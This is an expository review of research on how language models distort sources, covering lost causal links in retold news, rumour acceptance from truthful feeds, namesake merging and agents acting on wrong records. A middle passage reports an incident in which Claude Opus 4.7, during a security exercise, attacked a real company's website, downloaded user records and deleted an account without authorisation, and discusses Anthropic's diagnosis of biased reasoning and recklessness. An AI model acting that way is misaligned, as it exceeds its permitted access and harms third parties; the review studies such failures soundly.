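Causal Fading makes an account less connected, which is evidence against the coherence explanation. Park and colleagues found further evidence when they used a program to count causal connectives such as "because" and "as a result". The summaries contained 0.12 per hundred words and the stories 0.05.

The count did not rely on a model judge, but it is crude, and the program probably missed most of the ways a text can express a cause. At the average lengths of the two kinds of text, the count works out to about one connective for every three summaries and one for every ten stories.

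Writers also leave causes unstated when readers will supply them. In *Implicitness of Discourse Relations*, Torabi Asr and Demberg studied a large collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators had marked how each sentence related to the next. Their results support the idea that readers expect neighbouring sentences to be causally connected, which lets writers omit "because". ReTold-2k includes "There was shelling, and there were deaths" as an example of Causal Fading, but most readers would probably conclude that the shelling killed people. However, Torabi Asr and Demberg also cite a 1995 experiment by Millis and colleagues in which readers reliably inferred a cause only when the text contained "because". A story with fewer connectives may therefore seem just as coherent to readers, or less so.

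Models may also drop causal words whenever they rewrite a personal account. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 first-person narratives without having to adopt a new narrator. Causal connectives still became rarer, by about half a standard deviation, and this happened even when the prompt asked the models to preserve the author's voice. Abstract nouns such as "realization" and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common. The new versions read as though the narrator had already understood everything, so they may sound more settled while explaining less. A general tendency to drop causal words when rewriting cannot account for the whole gap in ReTold-2k, though, because the summaries were rewrites too.

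A more specific possible cause is the story prompt's request for a style "vivid enough to be illustrated in 4 storyboard images", a phrase left over from the earlier project for which the researchers had first built the collection. Writing for illustration can affect how well a text preserves causes and effects. *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing excerpts from 82 oral-history interviews for illustration. One system condensed each excerpt into a single continuous narrative, and the other divided it into six scenes. For preserving the flow of events and the order of causes, a model judge gave the continuous narratives an average of 4.48 out of 5 and the scenes 3.03.

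In that experiment, the continuous narratives preserved causes better, and requiring separate scenes damaged them. The storyboard line could have had the same effect on the news stories. However, the continuous narratives ran separate memories together, scoring 1.69 for clear transitions between memories, compared with 4.91 for the scenes. In more than two thirds of the interviews, better scenes came with poorer preservation of the testimony.

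Length is another possible cause. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had to leave out more, and a sentence that names an attacker or a cause is easy to shorten. The table shows less Selective Omission in stories, but it excludes the omissions that the judges excused as natural for the narrator, which were more than half of those they found in stories. With those included, the judges must have objected to omissions in roughly two thirds of the stories or more, compared with 43.7% of the summaries.

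The prompt's fixed format may even have inflated the automatic count of new dates and times. Two thirds of those in the stories did not match any in the article, against 12% in the summaries. But the stories contained fewer than two each on average, and the prompt required every story to open with the year and month in a set format, which simple text matching could easily treat as new. It is harder to explain in this way why the stories kept only 32% of place names when the summaries kept 56%.

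Expectations about a genre can lead models to add facts as well as remove them, even outside storytelling. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had models turn patients' own accounts of their symptoms into clinical vignettes, the short case descriptions used in medical examinations. The vignettes were shorter than the accounts, but the models also added details typical of vignettes. In one set of rewrites, 34% included an invented age in years for the patient. The models were moving away from narrative, so the most likely reason they added ages is that doctors' case descriptions usually begin with one.

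The errors in ReTold-2k most likely to be driven by coherence are Claim Laundering and Invented Addition. Presenting a police allegation as fact makes an account more settled, as dropping "may" does. The judges found this error more often in summaries than in stories, which again counts against coherence as the cause. But the comparison is uneven, because a judge could excuse a narrator who had lived through the events for not citing the police, but could never excuse a summary for the same omission.

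Invented Addition increased in the stories, from 41.7% to 54.6%. The category includes both invented causes or blame and new details that don't connect events, and the published totals do not separate them. The Cagliari story may contain an example of the first kind. In the quoted part of the article, the man persuades the woman to visit and then allegedly rapes her. The story adds a conversation that gets out of hand and leads up to the assault. If nothing else in the article supports that addition, the same sentence omits the attacker and adds an unsupported link between events.

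Researchers could use the released stories to count such links separately from the added scenery. A new experiment could apply the test proposed for the warehouse file, with the same narrator for both versions and no storyboard line. For now, ReTold-2k is good evidence that this particular storytelling prompt makes responsibility less clear, but weak evidence that a tendency toward coherent accounts is the reason.

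### What a narrator may leave out

Someone who asks for an event to be told in a survivor's voice wants the text to differ from the news report. *The effect of social retelling on event recall* (2025) notes that people, too, are often less factual when they retell things in company than when they are trying to be accurate. A checker that counts every departure from the source as an error will reject all such retellings, so it needs to permit some departures and still catch serious distortions.

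Park and colleagues allow a narrator's viewpoint to affect what the narrator can see, know and feel, but not who harmed whom, what caused the harm or whether a claim is still in dispute. They instructed the judges that no viewpoint ever warrants a change to "who did what to whom, and what caused what". The judges excused about a third of all the distortions they found in stories but fewer than 4% of the cases of Causal Fading, a low figure that mostly reflects those instructions.

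The three authors also disagreed about how to apply the distinction. They independently labelled 50 cases that had divided the judges. In 18 of these, both judges had found a distortion but only one had thought it warranted. One author called 15 of the 18 warranted and none unwarranted, another called 2 warranted and 12 unwarranted, and the third called 5 warranted and 5 unwarranted. Each saw no distortion in the rest. Their agreement score was −0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

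In the other 32 cases, the judges had disagreed about whether there was any distortion. The authors' agreement was higher here, at 0.38, and Park and colleagues conclude that people "converge" on whether a distortion occurred but disagree about whether it was warranted. "Converge" seems too strong, since all three authors gave the same answer in only 13 of the 32 cases. The team also chose these cases because the judges had disagreed, so the cases were unusually hard and cannot show how often people would disagree about an ordinary story.

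Park and colleagues also report that the judges disagreed on 65.9% of accountability judgements that involved the perpetrator and on only 2.7% of the rest. They take this as a sign that judges disagree more when responsibility is at issue. But judges recorded whom a distortion affected only after finding one, so the thousands of cases in which both judges found nothing all fall into the second group and count as agreement. The difference would be large even if judgements involving the perpetrator were no harder than the rest.

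The disagreement about viewpoint is still real. Suppose an article reports that the army burned a village, and a model retells it in the voice of a survivor who was hiding and saw no soldiers. "The village burned" may be all she can honestly say. One could argue that readers understand the limits of a first-person account and don't expect it to identify who was responsible. But a reader who sees only the story won't learn that anyone burned the village, even though the article identified the army.

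The strict rule seems right for stories that people will read instead of the news report, but a limited narrator can still follow it. The survivor can say that she never saw who set the fire and learned only later that it was the army. If she never learned who did, she can at least say that someone set it, which keeps her viewpoint and tells the reader that a person was responsible.

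## Supplying links between true facts

The retold news stories often lost causes that the articles had stated, but models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a connection that nobody reported. Hu, He and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Liverpool, tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026). They gave models short feeds of truthful social-media posts and then showed them a rumour that no single post established. Most of the models accepted the rumour most of the time. The team calls this error narrative overfitting, in which a model infers a link between true statements, treats it as an established fact and is too confident in the conclusion.

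### The first victim and the thirteen hostages

One feed of seven posts was about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the beginning of the attack and later reported his death. The rumour was that he was the first victim. In the published example, the model accepted the rumour in all five runs, and in one run it gave the reason "Timeline suggests early encounter".

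Both facts about Merabet could be true even if he was not the first victim. Concluding that he was requires a further premise, that nobody died before him. Neither fact establishes this. He could have been there from the first shot and died last, and his early place in the feed does not show that he died early, because posts need not mention people in the order in which they died.

Another feed had six posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café. The posts described hostages visible through the windows and a count of 13 people, and the rumour was that there were 13 hostages inside. Three of the five runs accepted the rumour. Hu and colleagues say the missing premise is that everyone counted was a hostage. For the rumour to follow, the count must also have included every hostage in the building.

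These are the same kind of error as treating Keller's hired van as the van in the yard. Every post would pass a check of its atomic claims.

Some of the other examples are easier to excuse. In a feed about the Germanwings crash, the posts reported that the radar signal was lost and then gave a time of 9.39 UTC. The model took this as the time the signal was lost, as most people probably would. It made a much bigger leap with the feed about the protests in Ferguson. The posts described growing coverage of Michael Brown's character, and the model concluded that the police were running a smear campaign, a claim that requires evidence of what the police intended.

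### How often models accepted the rumours

The study used 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, the researchers selected true posts and ordered them into a feed meant to suggest it, leaving out any source that stated it outright. A model first read the feed without seeing the rumour and reported its interpretation of the main claim and its confidence. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. Each model did this five times per rumour.

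Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, at 55.4%. The much older Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 91.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and was the newest model in the study, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. But larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, acceptance rose with size, from 55.4% to 71.9%. Asking two small models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo feeds also raised acceptance, by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points.

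The evidence that models were overconfident is weaker. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the runs accepted the rumour after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more. But that confidence was about the model's first report, which it wrote before seeing the rumour. A model could be rightly sure that Merabet died in the attack and much less sure that he died first.

The study may also cover fewer distinct rumours than the total it reports. The dataset lists 126 rumours about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view in 2015, but ten of the 14 acceptance rates for that event are exact multiples of one thirtieth, which is what six rumours with five runs each would produce. Another part of the study uses the 158 rumours left after the team removed duplicates, and the main results may be based on about that many.

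### Why five readers are not five witnesses

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a second stage would catch the errors. When they counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three of a model's five runs had accepted it, the acceptance rate was between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model family. They also gave a model judge the original feed and all five first reports, with their reasoning, and it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. The judge was a small model that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as a reader, which may be one reason it did not correct more of them. It sometimes disagreed with the majority, and rejected the claim that the suspect in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, which four of five runs had accepted.

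Voting corrects errors when voters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Neither condition held here. If each of five runs had an independent 70% chance of accepting any given rumour, a majority would accept about 84% of them, so voting would increase errors. Voting actually produced rates close to those of individual runs, which averaged about 65% to 77% in the four model families. This suggests that the five runs tended to give the same answer to the same rumour.

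That is unsurprising, because all five came from the same model reading the same posts. If five people read the warehouse file and all conclude that Keller's van was in the yard, still only one guard saw a van. Their agreement shows that the file makes the conclusion tempting. A second guard who had noted the number plate would add evidence, even if nobody else agreed with him.

The danger grows when systems pass summaries to each other. A later reader may see five reports naming Merabet as the first victim and have no way to tell that they all came from one feed. Hu and colleagues suggest recording which posts support each conclusion and which connections a model added, so that a later system does not count the same inference several times.

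### What the acceptance rates measure

The rumours in the study were labelled "false" or "unverified", and an unverified rumour may be true, so an acceptance rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of the answers were false. The study measures the acceptance of unsupported rumours, which is a failure of faithfulness.

Some of the accepted answers may be reasonable. The models had to judge whether the feed supported a rumour and could answer only true or false, with no option for a rumour that was plausible but unproven. Evidence can support a claim without proving it, and Merabet's presence at the start does make it more likely that he died first.

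The feeds were also adversarial. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, a simpler procedure for preparing the feeds reduced acceptance from 77.0% to 26.8%. Ordinary posts about an event are not usually arranged to mislead a model summarising them, so the main figures are weak evidence of how often the error occurs in normal use.

The question itself could also have suggested the link. A reader who knows that an officer was present and later died may not think about who died first until somebody asks. Hu and colleagues partly address this in a separate test of three small models on 158 rumours. With the feeds, the models judged the rumours true in 57% to 89% of readings. With the same instructions but no posts, they did so in at most 5.5%, and when asked to use their general knowledge instead, in 5.8% to 19.8%. Prior belief in the rumours therefore explains only a small part of the result.

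The posts clearly affected the acceptance rates, but the question may have too. A useful comparison would ask the model about the same rumours after it had read ordinary posts from the same event. Hu and colleagues assembled such feeds but used them only to test the Grounded Monitor, a tool that checks whether any single post establishes a claim. The acceptance rates also come entirely from the second step, after the model had seen the rumour, so they do not show how often a model asked for a summary would have written "the first victim" on its own. Readers of summaries would most want to know that rate.

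Nor can the study show that these errors are coherence-driven, because the researchers never varied how connected an account the models had to give.

### Valid links produce similar responses

Hu and colleagues tested six small open models on 223 misleading feeds. For each feed, they found the post that most increased a model's belief in the rumour when the model read it alone. Removing that post changed the answer from true to false in an average of 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But adding the same posts to ordinary reports did not consistently make the models believe the rumours more, so a post's influence depended on what surrounded it.

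This fits the idea that models accept a link because it completes a story, but good evidence often completes a story too. A van's number plate means little until somebody finds a hire record with the same number. The researchers therefore built synthetic worlds, which are small invented sets of facts. They knew every relation in these worlds and could calculate which claims followed from the posts. For example, if one post places a lamp in a box and another places the box in a cellar, the lamp must be in the cellar, although neither post mentions both the lamp and the cellar.

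Three models accepted 96.3% to 100% of the claims that the posts did establish, including those that required several steps. A model that refused to connect separate statements would fail at this, so general reluctance to draw links would be a poor remedy for narrative overfitting.

Hu and colleagues had hoped that misleading feeds would leave a recognisable pattern in the models' responses. They measured how much each post, read alone, moved a model's belief in the claim, then how widely those effects varied within a feed. For the real events, the effects varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary reports. If one feed of each kind is picked at random, the misleading one has a 72% chance of showing more variation.

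In the synthetic worlds, the corresponding chance that a misleading feed showed a stronger pattern than one with a valid conclusion was 28%, 41% and 51% in the three models, where 50% means no difference. The pattern therefore did not indicate a bad inference, and in one model it was clearly stronger when the inference was good. Misleading feeds also looked much like feeds the same procedure wrote from randomly chosen facts. These results do not prove that a model reasons the same way in each case, because the measure records only its responses to single posts. But a strong effect on the model can come from evidence or from suggestion, so anyone who wants to know whether a link is justified has to check it against the posts.

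### A real company in an invented exercise

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an incident in which a model acted on an unsupported link. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the incident in a September 2026 assessment. In a security exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into an invented company's chat application and find a user's name. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, the model found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked its website, downloading user records and deleting an account. The model mistook the same company for its target in four separate runs.

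The model knew that the names were almost the same and that it could reach the website from the exercise network, and from these two facts it concluded that the company was part of the exercise. The missing premise was that someone with the authority to approve the attack had done so. When Anthropic later questioned the model at points in the transcript, it usually suggested that the organisers had probably made an arrangement with a real company, although nobody had mentioned any such arrangement.

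Anthropic also replayed part of the transcript with changes. In the original version, the model continued to act against the website in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), as one would expect, since the model already believed the company was real. Evidence about permission, a premise the model had supplied for itself, had a much larger effect. A notice on the website forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of what remained was reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

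Hu and colleagues take the incident as an example of a model accepting a coherent explanation that true facts do not establish. Anthropic's diagnosis is different. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described this and two other incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic revised that view and identified two problems across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It called Opus 4.7's attack reckless because the model knew that the company it was attacking was real and almost never checked whether it had permission.

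Anthropic's diagnosis seems to fit this case better. When asked to divide its belief among three explanations, the model gave an average probability of 25% to the company being real and unrelated to the exercise, so it kept attacking without being fully convinced by its own story. The link also gave the model something to attack after its intended target had resisted for so long. A model under such pressure might accept a convenient premise whether or not it made the account more coherent.

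The incident also differs from the Liverpool feeds because the model's instructions falsely said it had no internet access. If that had been true, anything it could reach would have been part of the exercise. The inference was reasonable until the model recognised a real website, which should have led it to doubt the instructions. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same names and network details and asking only who owns each system, with no task to complete. If the model still placed the real company inside the exercise, pressure to finish the task could not be the whole explanation.

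## Merging people who share a name or a news story

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for an invented one with nearly the same name, and AI search summaries have made similar mistakes about people. In December 2025, leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was arranging there. They had read the false claim that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring in a Google AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears above search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador.

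### A shared name and a confusion of roles

The First Nation apologised and Google changed its results, but for a time, searching for MacIsaac's name with a town connected to the other man still produced a summary that attributed a sexual assault conviction to MacIsaac. This supports the explanation that Google's system had merged the two men. Google acknowledged only in general terms that its summaries can misinterpret web content.

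MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. He alleged that the summary had also said he was on the national sex offender registry, and that the product's design was defective. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that he ended the suit on 29 July. The court notice gives no reason, and no judge ruled on his claims. It is also unclear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), but CKOM, a Canadian radio station, quoted a passage from his lawsuit stating that it had not.

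In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered the courts in Tübingen for decades, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes an answer in which a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau confesses in court to charges of child abuse. Copilot also supplied his address and telephone number, and presented him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. The abuser, the escapee and the cheat were all defendants in cases he had reported on.

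Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused Bernklau, a court reporter, of crimes he had covered. Microsoft removed the claims, but they returned a few days later. Prosecutors declined to act because no real person had written the claims. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Bernklau suggested that his court reports had caused the error.

If he is right, the two incidents involve different errors. A first name, an age or a home town would distinguish articles about one MacIsaac from articles about the other. Bernklau's name and the crimes appeared in the same articles, so matching his name more accurately would not have helped. Copilot had to identify the name at the top of a court report as the writer's. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names, so his may often have been the only full name in the article.

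The same confusion of roles may have affected James Keene, an American author and former FBI operative. He alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The television series "Black Bird", based on his story, follows his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. The summaries may have attributed the other man's crimes to Keene, though this is only a guess. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on a legal news blog, reports that a judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026 and that his allegations remain unproven.

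Even a full name can belong to several people. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes an automated system that merged Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550) with a namesake from the same Italian family who lived a century later. Some tools, such as *mimeo* (2026), therefore check whether a name is ambiguous before gathering sources.

### Five hundred ambiguous names

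Incidents like these rarely show what information the model had. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, produced the error under controlled conditions, using models that are now several generations old. They built a collection called AmbigBio by picking 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. On average, each name belonged to 4.6 people with their own Wikipedia pages.

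For each name, a search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each, covering an average of 2.2 people with that name. Chiang and Lee prompted the models to write "an accurate, engaging, and concise biography of the person" using only those passages. They kept the page titles, including labels such as "(swimmer)", so the models often had an explicit sign that two passages were about different people.

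One of the names was Dick Hanley. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is right for a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is right for an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each individual claim in the model's paragraph, but the paragraph presents the two men as one person.

### Two ways to score a biography

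Researchers often check biographies with FActScore, a measure that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the share of a text's atomic claims that a knowledge source supports:

FActScore = (1/|A|) Σ_{a∈A} 1[C supports a]

Here A is the set of claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source, such as Wikipedia. The bracket is 1 when C supports the claim and 0 when it does not. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that this measures precision but not how much the text leaves out.

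The Hanley paragraph scores 100%, because FActScore lets one man's page support the birth and another's support the death. Chiang and Lee therefore proposed D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. It first sorts the claims into groups A₁, A₂ and so on, placing two claims together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they concern the same individual. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page, Cᵢ:

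D-FActScore = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ_{a∈Aᵢ} 1[Cᵢ supports a]

Consider this invented biography:

> Ruth Amsel, born in Graz in 1911, studied botany in Vienna and catalogued the mosses of Tyrol. She won the national chess championship in 1952 and 1955, and died in Linz in 1988.

Suppose that a botanist and a chess player share the name, and that their pages support the claims as follows.

| Claim | Botanist's page | Chess player's page |
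|---|---|---|
| Born in Graz | Yes | No |
| Born in 1911 | Yes | No |
| Studied botany in Vienna | Yes | No |
| Catalogued the mosses of Tyrol | Yes | No |
| Won the championship in 1952 | No | Yes |
| Won the championship in 1955 | No | Yes |
| Died in Linz | No | Yes |
| Died in 1988 | No | No |

Seven of the eight claims have support on at least one page, so FActScore is 7/8, or 87.5%. A reader would take all eight to be about one woman, which puts them in a single group. The botanist matches that group best, and her page supports four of the claims, so D-FActScore is 4/8, or 50%. If the text had described two women called Ruth Amsel, each with her own facts, D-FActScore would be (4 + 3)/8, the same 87.5% as FActScore, so the merger accounts for the whole 37.5-point difference.

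But the measure gives every claim equal weight. A biography of MacIsaac with 19 correct claims and one conviction belonging to the other man would score 95%. D-FActScore also needs source text that can be separated by person, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge. Wikipedia gives each person their own page, but a court report contains both the journalist's name and the defendant's crimes, so a checker could easily repeat Copilot's mistake.

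FActScore is still used, sometimes with a partial remedy. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic text, checks each claim only against the Wikipedia article on the intended subject. This prevents a namesake's page from supporting a claim, but it requires knowing in advance whom the biography should describe.

### How often the models merged people

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people a reader would think each biography described and how many real people its facts came from.

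| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. When Chiang and Lee read the biographies, they found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages. That kept its individual claims accurate while it combined different people's lives. ChatGPT usually wrote about each person separately.

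Chiang and Lee then used models to score the biographies for all 500 names. The gap was 1.5 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Vicuna 7B, 5.7 for Tulu, 8.4 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 8.6 for the smaller Llama. These figures probably understate the problem, because on the 100 Llama biographies that people had also scored, the gap was 8.9 points with automatic scoring, little more than half the gap with human scoring. The larger Llama drew on more people per biography than the smaller one but was hardly better at keeping them apart.

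Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AmbigBio on models from 2025 or 2026. Since ChatGPT handled most of these names well in 2023, current models would probably do even better with five short, labelled passages. The closest recent evidence comes from *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), in which two models answered questions in a virtual world about people whose profiles they could consult. In 1,939 replies about the person speaking, neither model attributed someone else's facts to that person. Across all replies, one model made no such errors and the other mixed up five facts. But the examples involve people with different names, such as Xenia and Astrid, which makes the task much easier than AmbigBio.

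### Agents that act on the wrong record

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, still mix up the things they are handling. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested four open models on shopping and customer-service tasks, looking for false claims about the product, booking or account the agent had settled on. The share of runs with such a claim ranged from 0.4% for Gemma on retail tasks to 54.1% for Qwen on telecom tasks.

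Only some of these errors are entity conflation. In most of the shopping errors, the agent treated the customer's request as a fact about the product. For example, an agent asked for a waterproof jacket might describe its choice as waterproof because the customer wanted one. Zhu and colleagues also selected the shopping runs to contain many errors. The telecom figures are more relevant, because every such error from Qwen and Llama attached a fact from one record to another. Qwen made this error in 17.1% of the telecom runs it completed correctly, though that is only about seven of 41 runs.

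An agent can also change the wrong person's account. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 87 tasks from a standard test in which an agent serves a shop's customers, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match, and the researchers varied which customer came first. When the added customer came first, 13 agents changed the wrong customer's records or charged that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five. When the right customer came first, none of the 13 agents made a wrong change.

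In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied what the agent could see. A user might ask it to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. The agent could not undo a cancellation. The table gives the share of runs, across 16 such tasks, in which agents went ahead without resolving the ambiguity. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

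| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search showed how many records matched, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. Their mistakes in the shop probably came from the lookup, which didn't show that there was a second customer.

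In Lyu, Zhou and colleagues' *KC-Bench* (2026), the agents had access to the conflicting information. A simulated customer gave an email address that matched an account but a name that did not. The agents' instructions required the email, name and zip code to agree before they disclosed anything or changed an order. Agents noticed the conflict and protected the account in between 12% (gpt-oss-120b) and 73% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of 93 such tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so in 51%. Each model tried each task once. Some agents may have failed because they disregarded the procedure, since an agent could notice the mismatch and still reveal private data too early.

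### Is coherence the cause?

Zhao and colleagues explain the problem in terms of presupposition, which in linguistics means what a sentence takes for granted. A request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that only one reservation fits. The philosopher David Lewis observed that listeners supply a missing assumption of this kind unless someone objects. A search result with two reservations can likewise give an agent reason to question the assumption.

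If the second record is hidden, the agent receives no objection. Zhao and colleagues prove that when everything an agent may look up is the same with one record as with two, then

P(acts before asking | one record) = P(acts before asking | two records)

Any rule the agent follows can use only what it has seen, which is the same in both cases. If the evidence differs slightly, the two probabilities can differ only by as much as the evidence does. A more cautious agent would also ask more often when there is only one customer. The wrong-account changes in the shop are therefore mainly due to missing information, and we can learn very little about coherence from them. A lookup that also checked the customer's street could prevent them.

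When the search gave a count of two, most of the earlier agents could report that count when the researchers asked about it separately, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of the runs. Neither missing information nor misreading explains this. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high led it to open the second record in over 90% of runs instead of under 10%, and it then acted in under 5%. At low effort, it may have acted simply because it had not checked the second record.

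The wording of the request may also matter. Among 18 agents that reliably handled the single-record tasks, the share of runs with a count of two in which they acted rose from 65% to 78% when the user added that there was only one reservation. The records held the same evidence, so the user's claim seems to have made the error more common. But across all 31 agents tested, the increase was only about 7 points, which is within the noise. The added sentence also pressured the agent to believe there was one reservation, without asking for a connected account.

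AmbigBio comes closer to testing coherence, since the models usually had passages about both people and had to write continuous text. One biography of John Hemming combined facts about three men. It began with an explorer raised in England, who "went on to study" at a second man's grammar school before earning a third man's degree in physics. The words "went on to" and "before" arrange events from separate lives into a sequence that the sources don't support. This makes the account more connected than its sources, which is the first condition for a coherence-driven error.

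Chiang and Lee did not test the second condition, because they always asked for a biography. Their prompt also referred to "the person", and each of its two example answers described one individual. A model that took this to mean there was only one person would merge the namesakes even in a plain list of facts. The wording did not force a merger, though, since ChatGPT received the same prompt and described an average of 2.2 people. Llama may also have merged people by copying sentences about two men and placing them side by side under the same name, which makes them read as one life.

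A better experiment would use the same passages with four requests, each asking for either a list of facts or a continuous biography, and referring either to "the person" or to anyone with that name. If merging depended on the phrase "the person" in both formats, presupposition would explain it. If biographies produced more mergers than lists under both wordings, coherence would be the better explanation. As in the warehouse test, some names should belong to only one person, here someone with two unconnected careers.

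## Reducing conflicting sources to one answer

Whether a single answer distorts conflicting sources depends on why they disagree. The tidy account of the warehouse fire left out the neighbour who contradicted the guard, although nothing in the file shows which of them was mistaken. But if two web pages give different populations for a town because one page is ten years old, a good answer gives the newer figure.

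### Why sources disagree

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements among search results into four kinds and proposes a proper response to each. Its dataset, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two annotators classified every question independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The table also shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, gave the proper response when the prompt didn't mention conflicts.

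| Kind of conflict | Example | Proper response | Questions | Proper responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pages date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" or 10 April 1912 | Give one clear answer | 161 | 78.4% |
| Ambiguity | The "biggest airport" differs by area and by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 | 83.3% |
| Differing opinions or research results | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report the disagreement neutrally | 115 | 36.2% |
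| Outdated information | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, with or without the older ones | 62 | 74.2% (with errors) |
| Error | One page gives the wrong release date for a television season | Ignore the faulty page | 5 | 74.2% (with outdated information) |

The team chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches. Conflicts over namesakes usually count as ambiguity, since the facts about both Dick Hanleys can be true at once. The conflict between the guard and the neighbour is harder to classify. One of them made an error, but a writer cannot tell which, so their conflict calls for the same response as a dispute between researchers.

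Presenting every difference as a dispute is also a distortion. One model, asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, answered 258 and then added that other sources put the number above 260. The 258 figure was an old count, and a better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the lower numbers as older. When Cattan and colleagues read 40 improper answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that the model often hedged or listed several possible answers when the sources agreed or some were out of date. Such answers express more doubt than the evidence supports, which is the opposite of a coherence-driven error.

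Another improper answer did reconcile its sources, by treating one event as two. One page correctly reported that the fifth season of "Prison Break" premiered on 4 April 2017, and another wrongly gave the release date as 30 May. The answer stated that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, which made both pages appear to be right.

The 36.2% for differing opinions depends heavily on the judge, so it is weaker evidence that models hide disputes than it looks. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. Their own model judge approved 82.4% of its answers about differing opinions and 72.7% of those about outdated information, so differing opinions was no longer the hardest category. Neither judge saw the search results, so neither could check whether an answer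 had left out a viewpoint.

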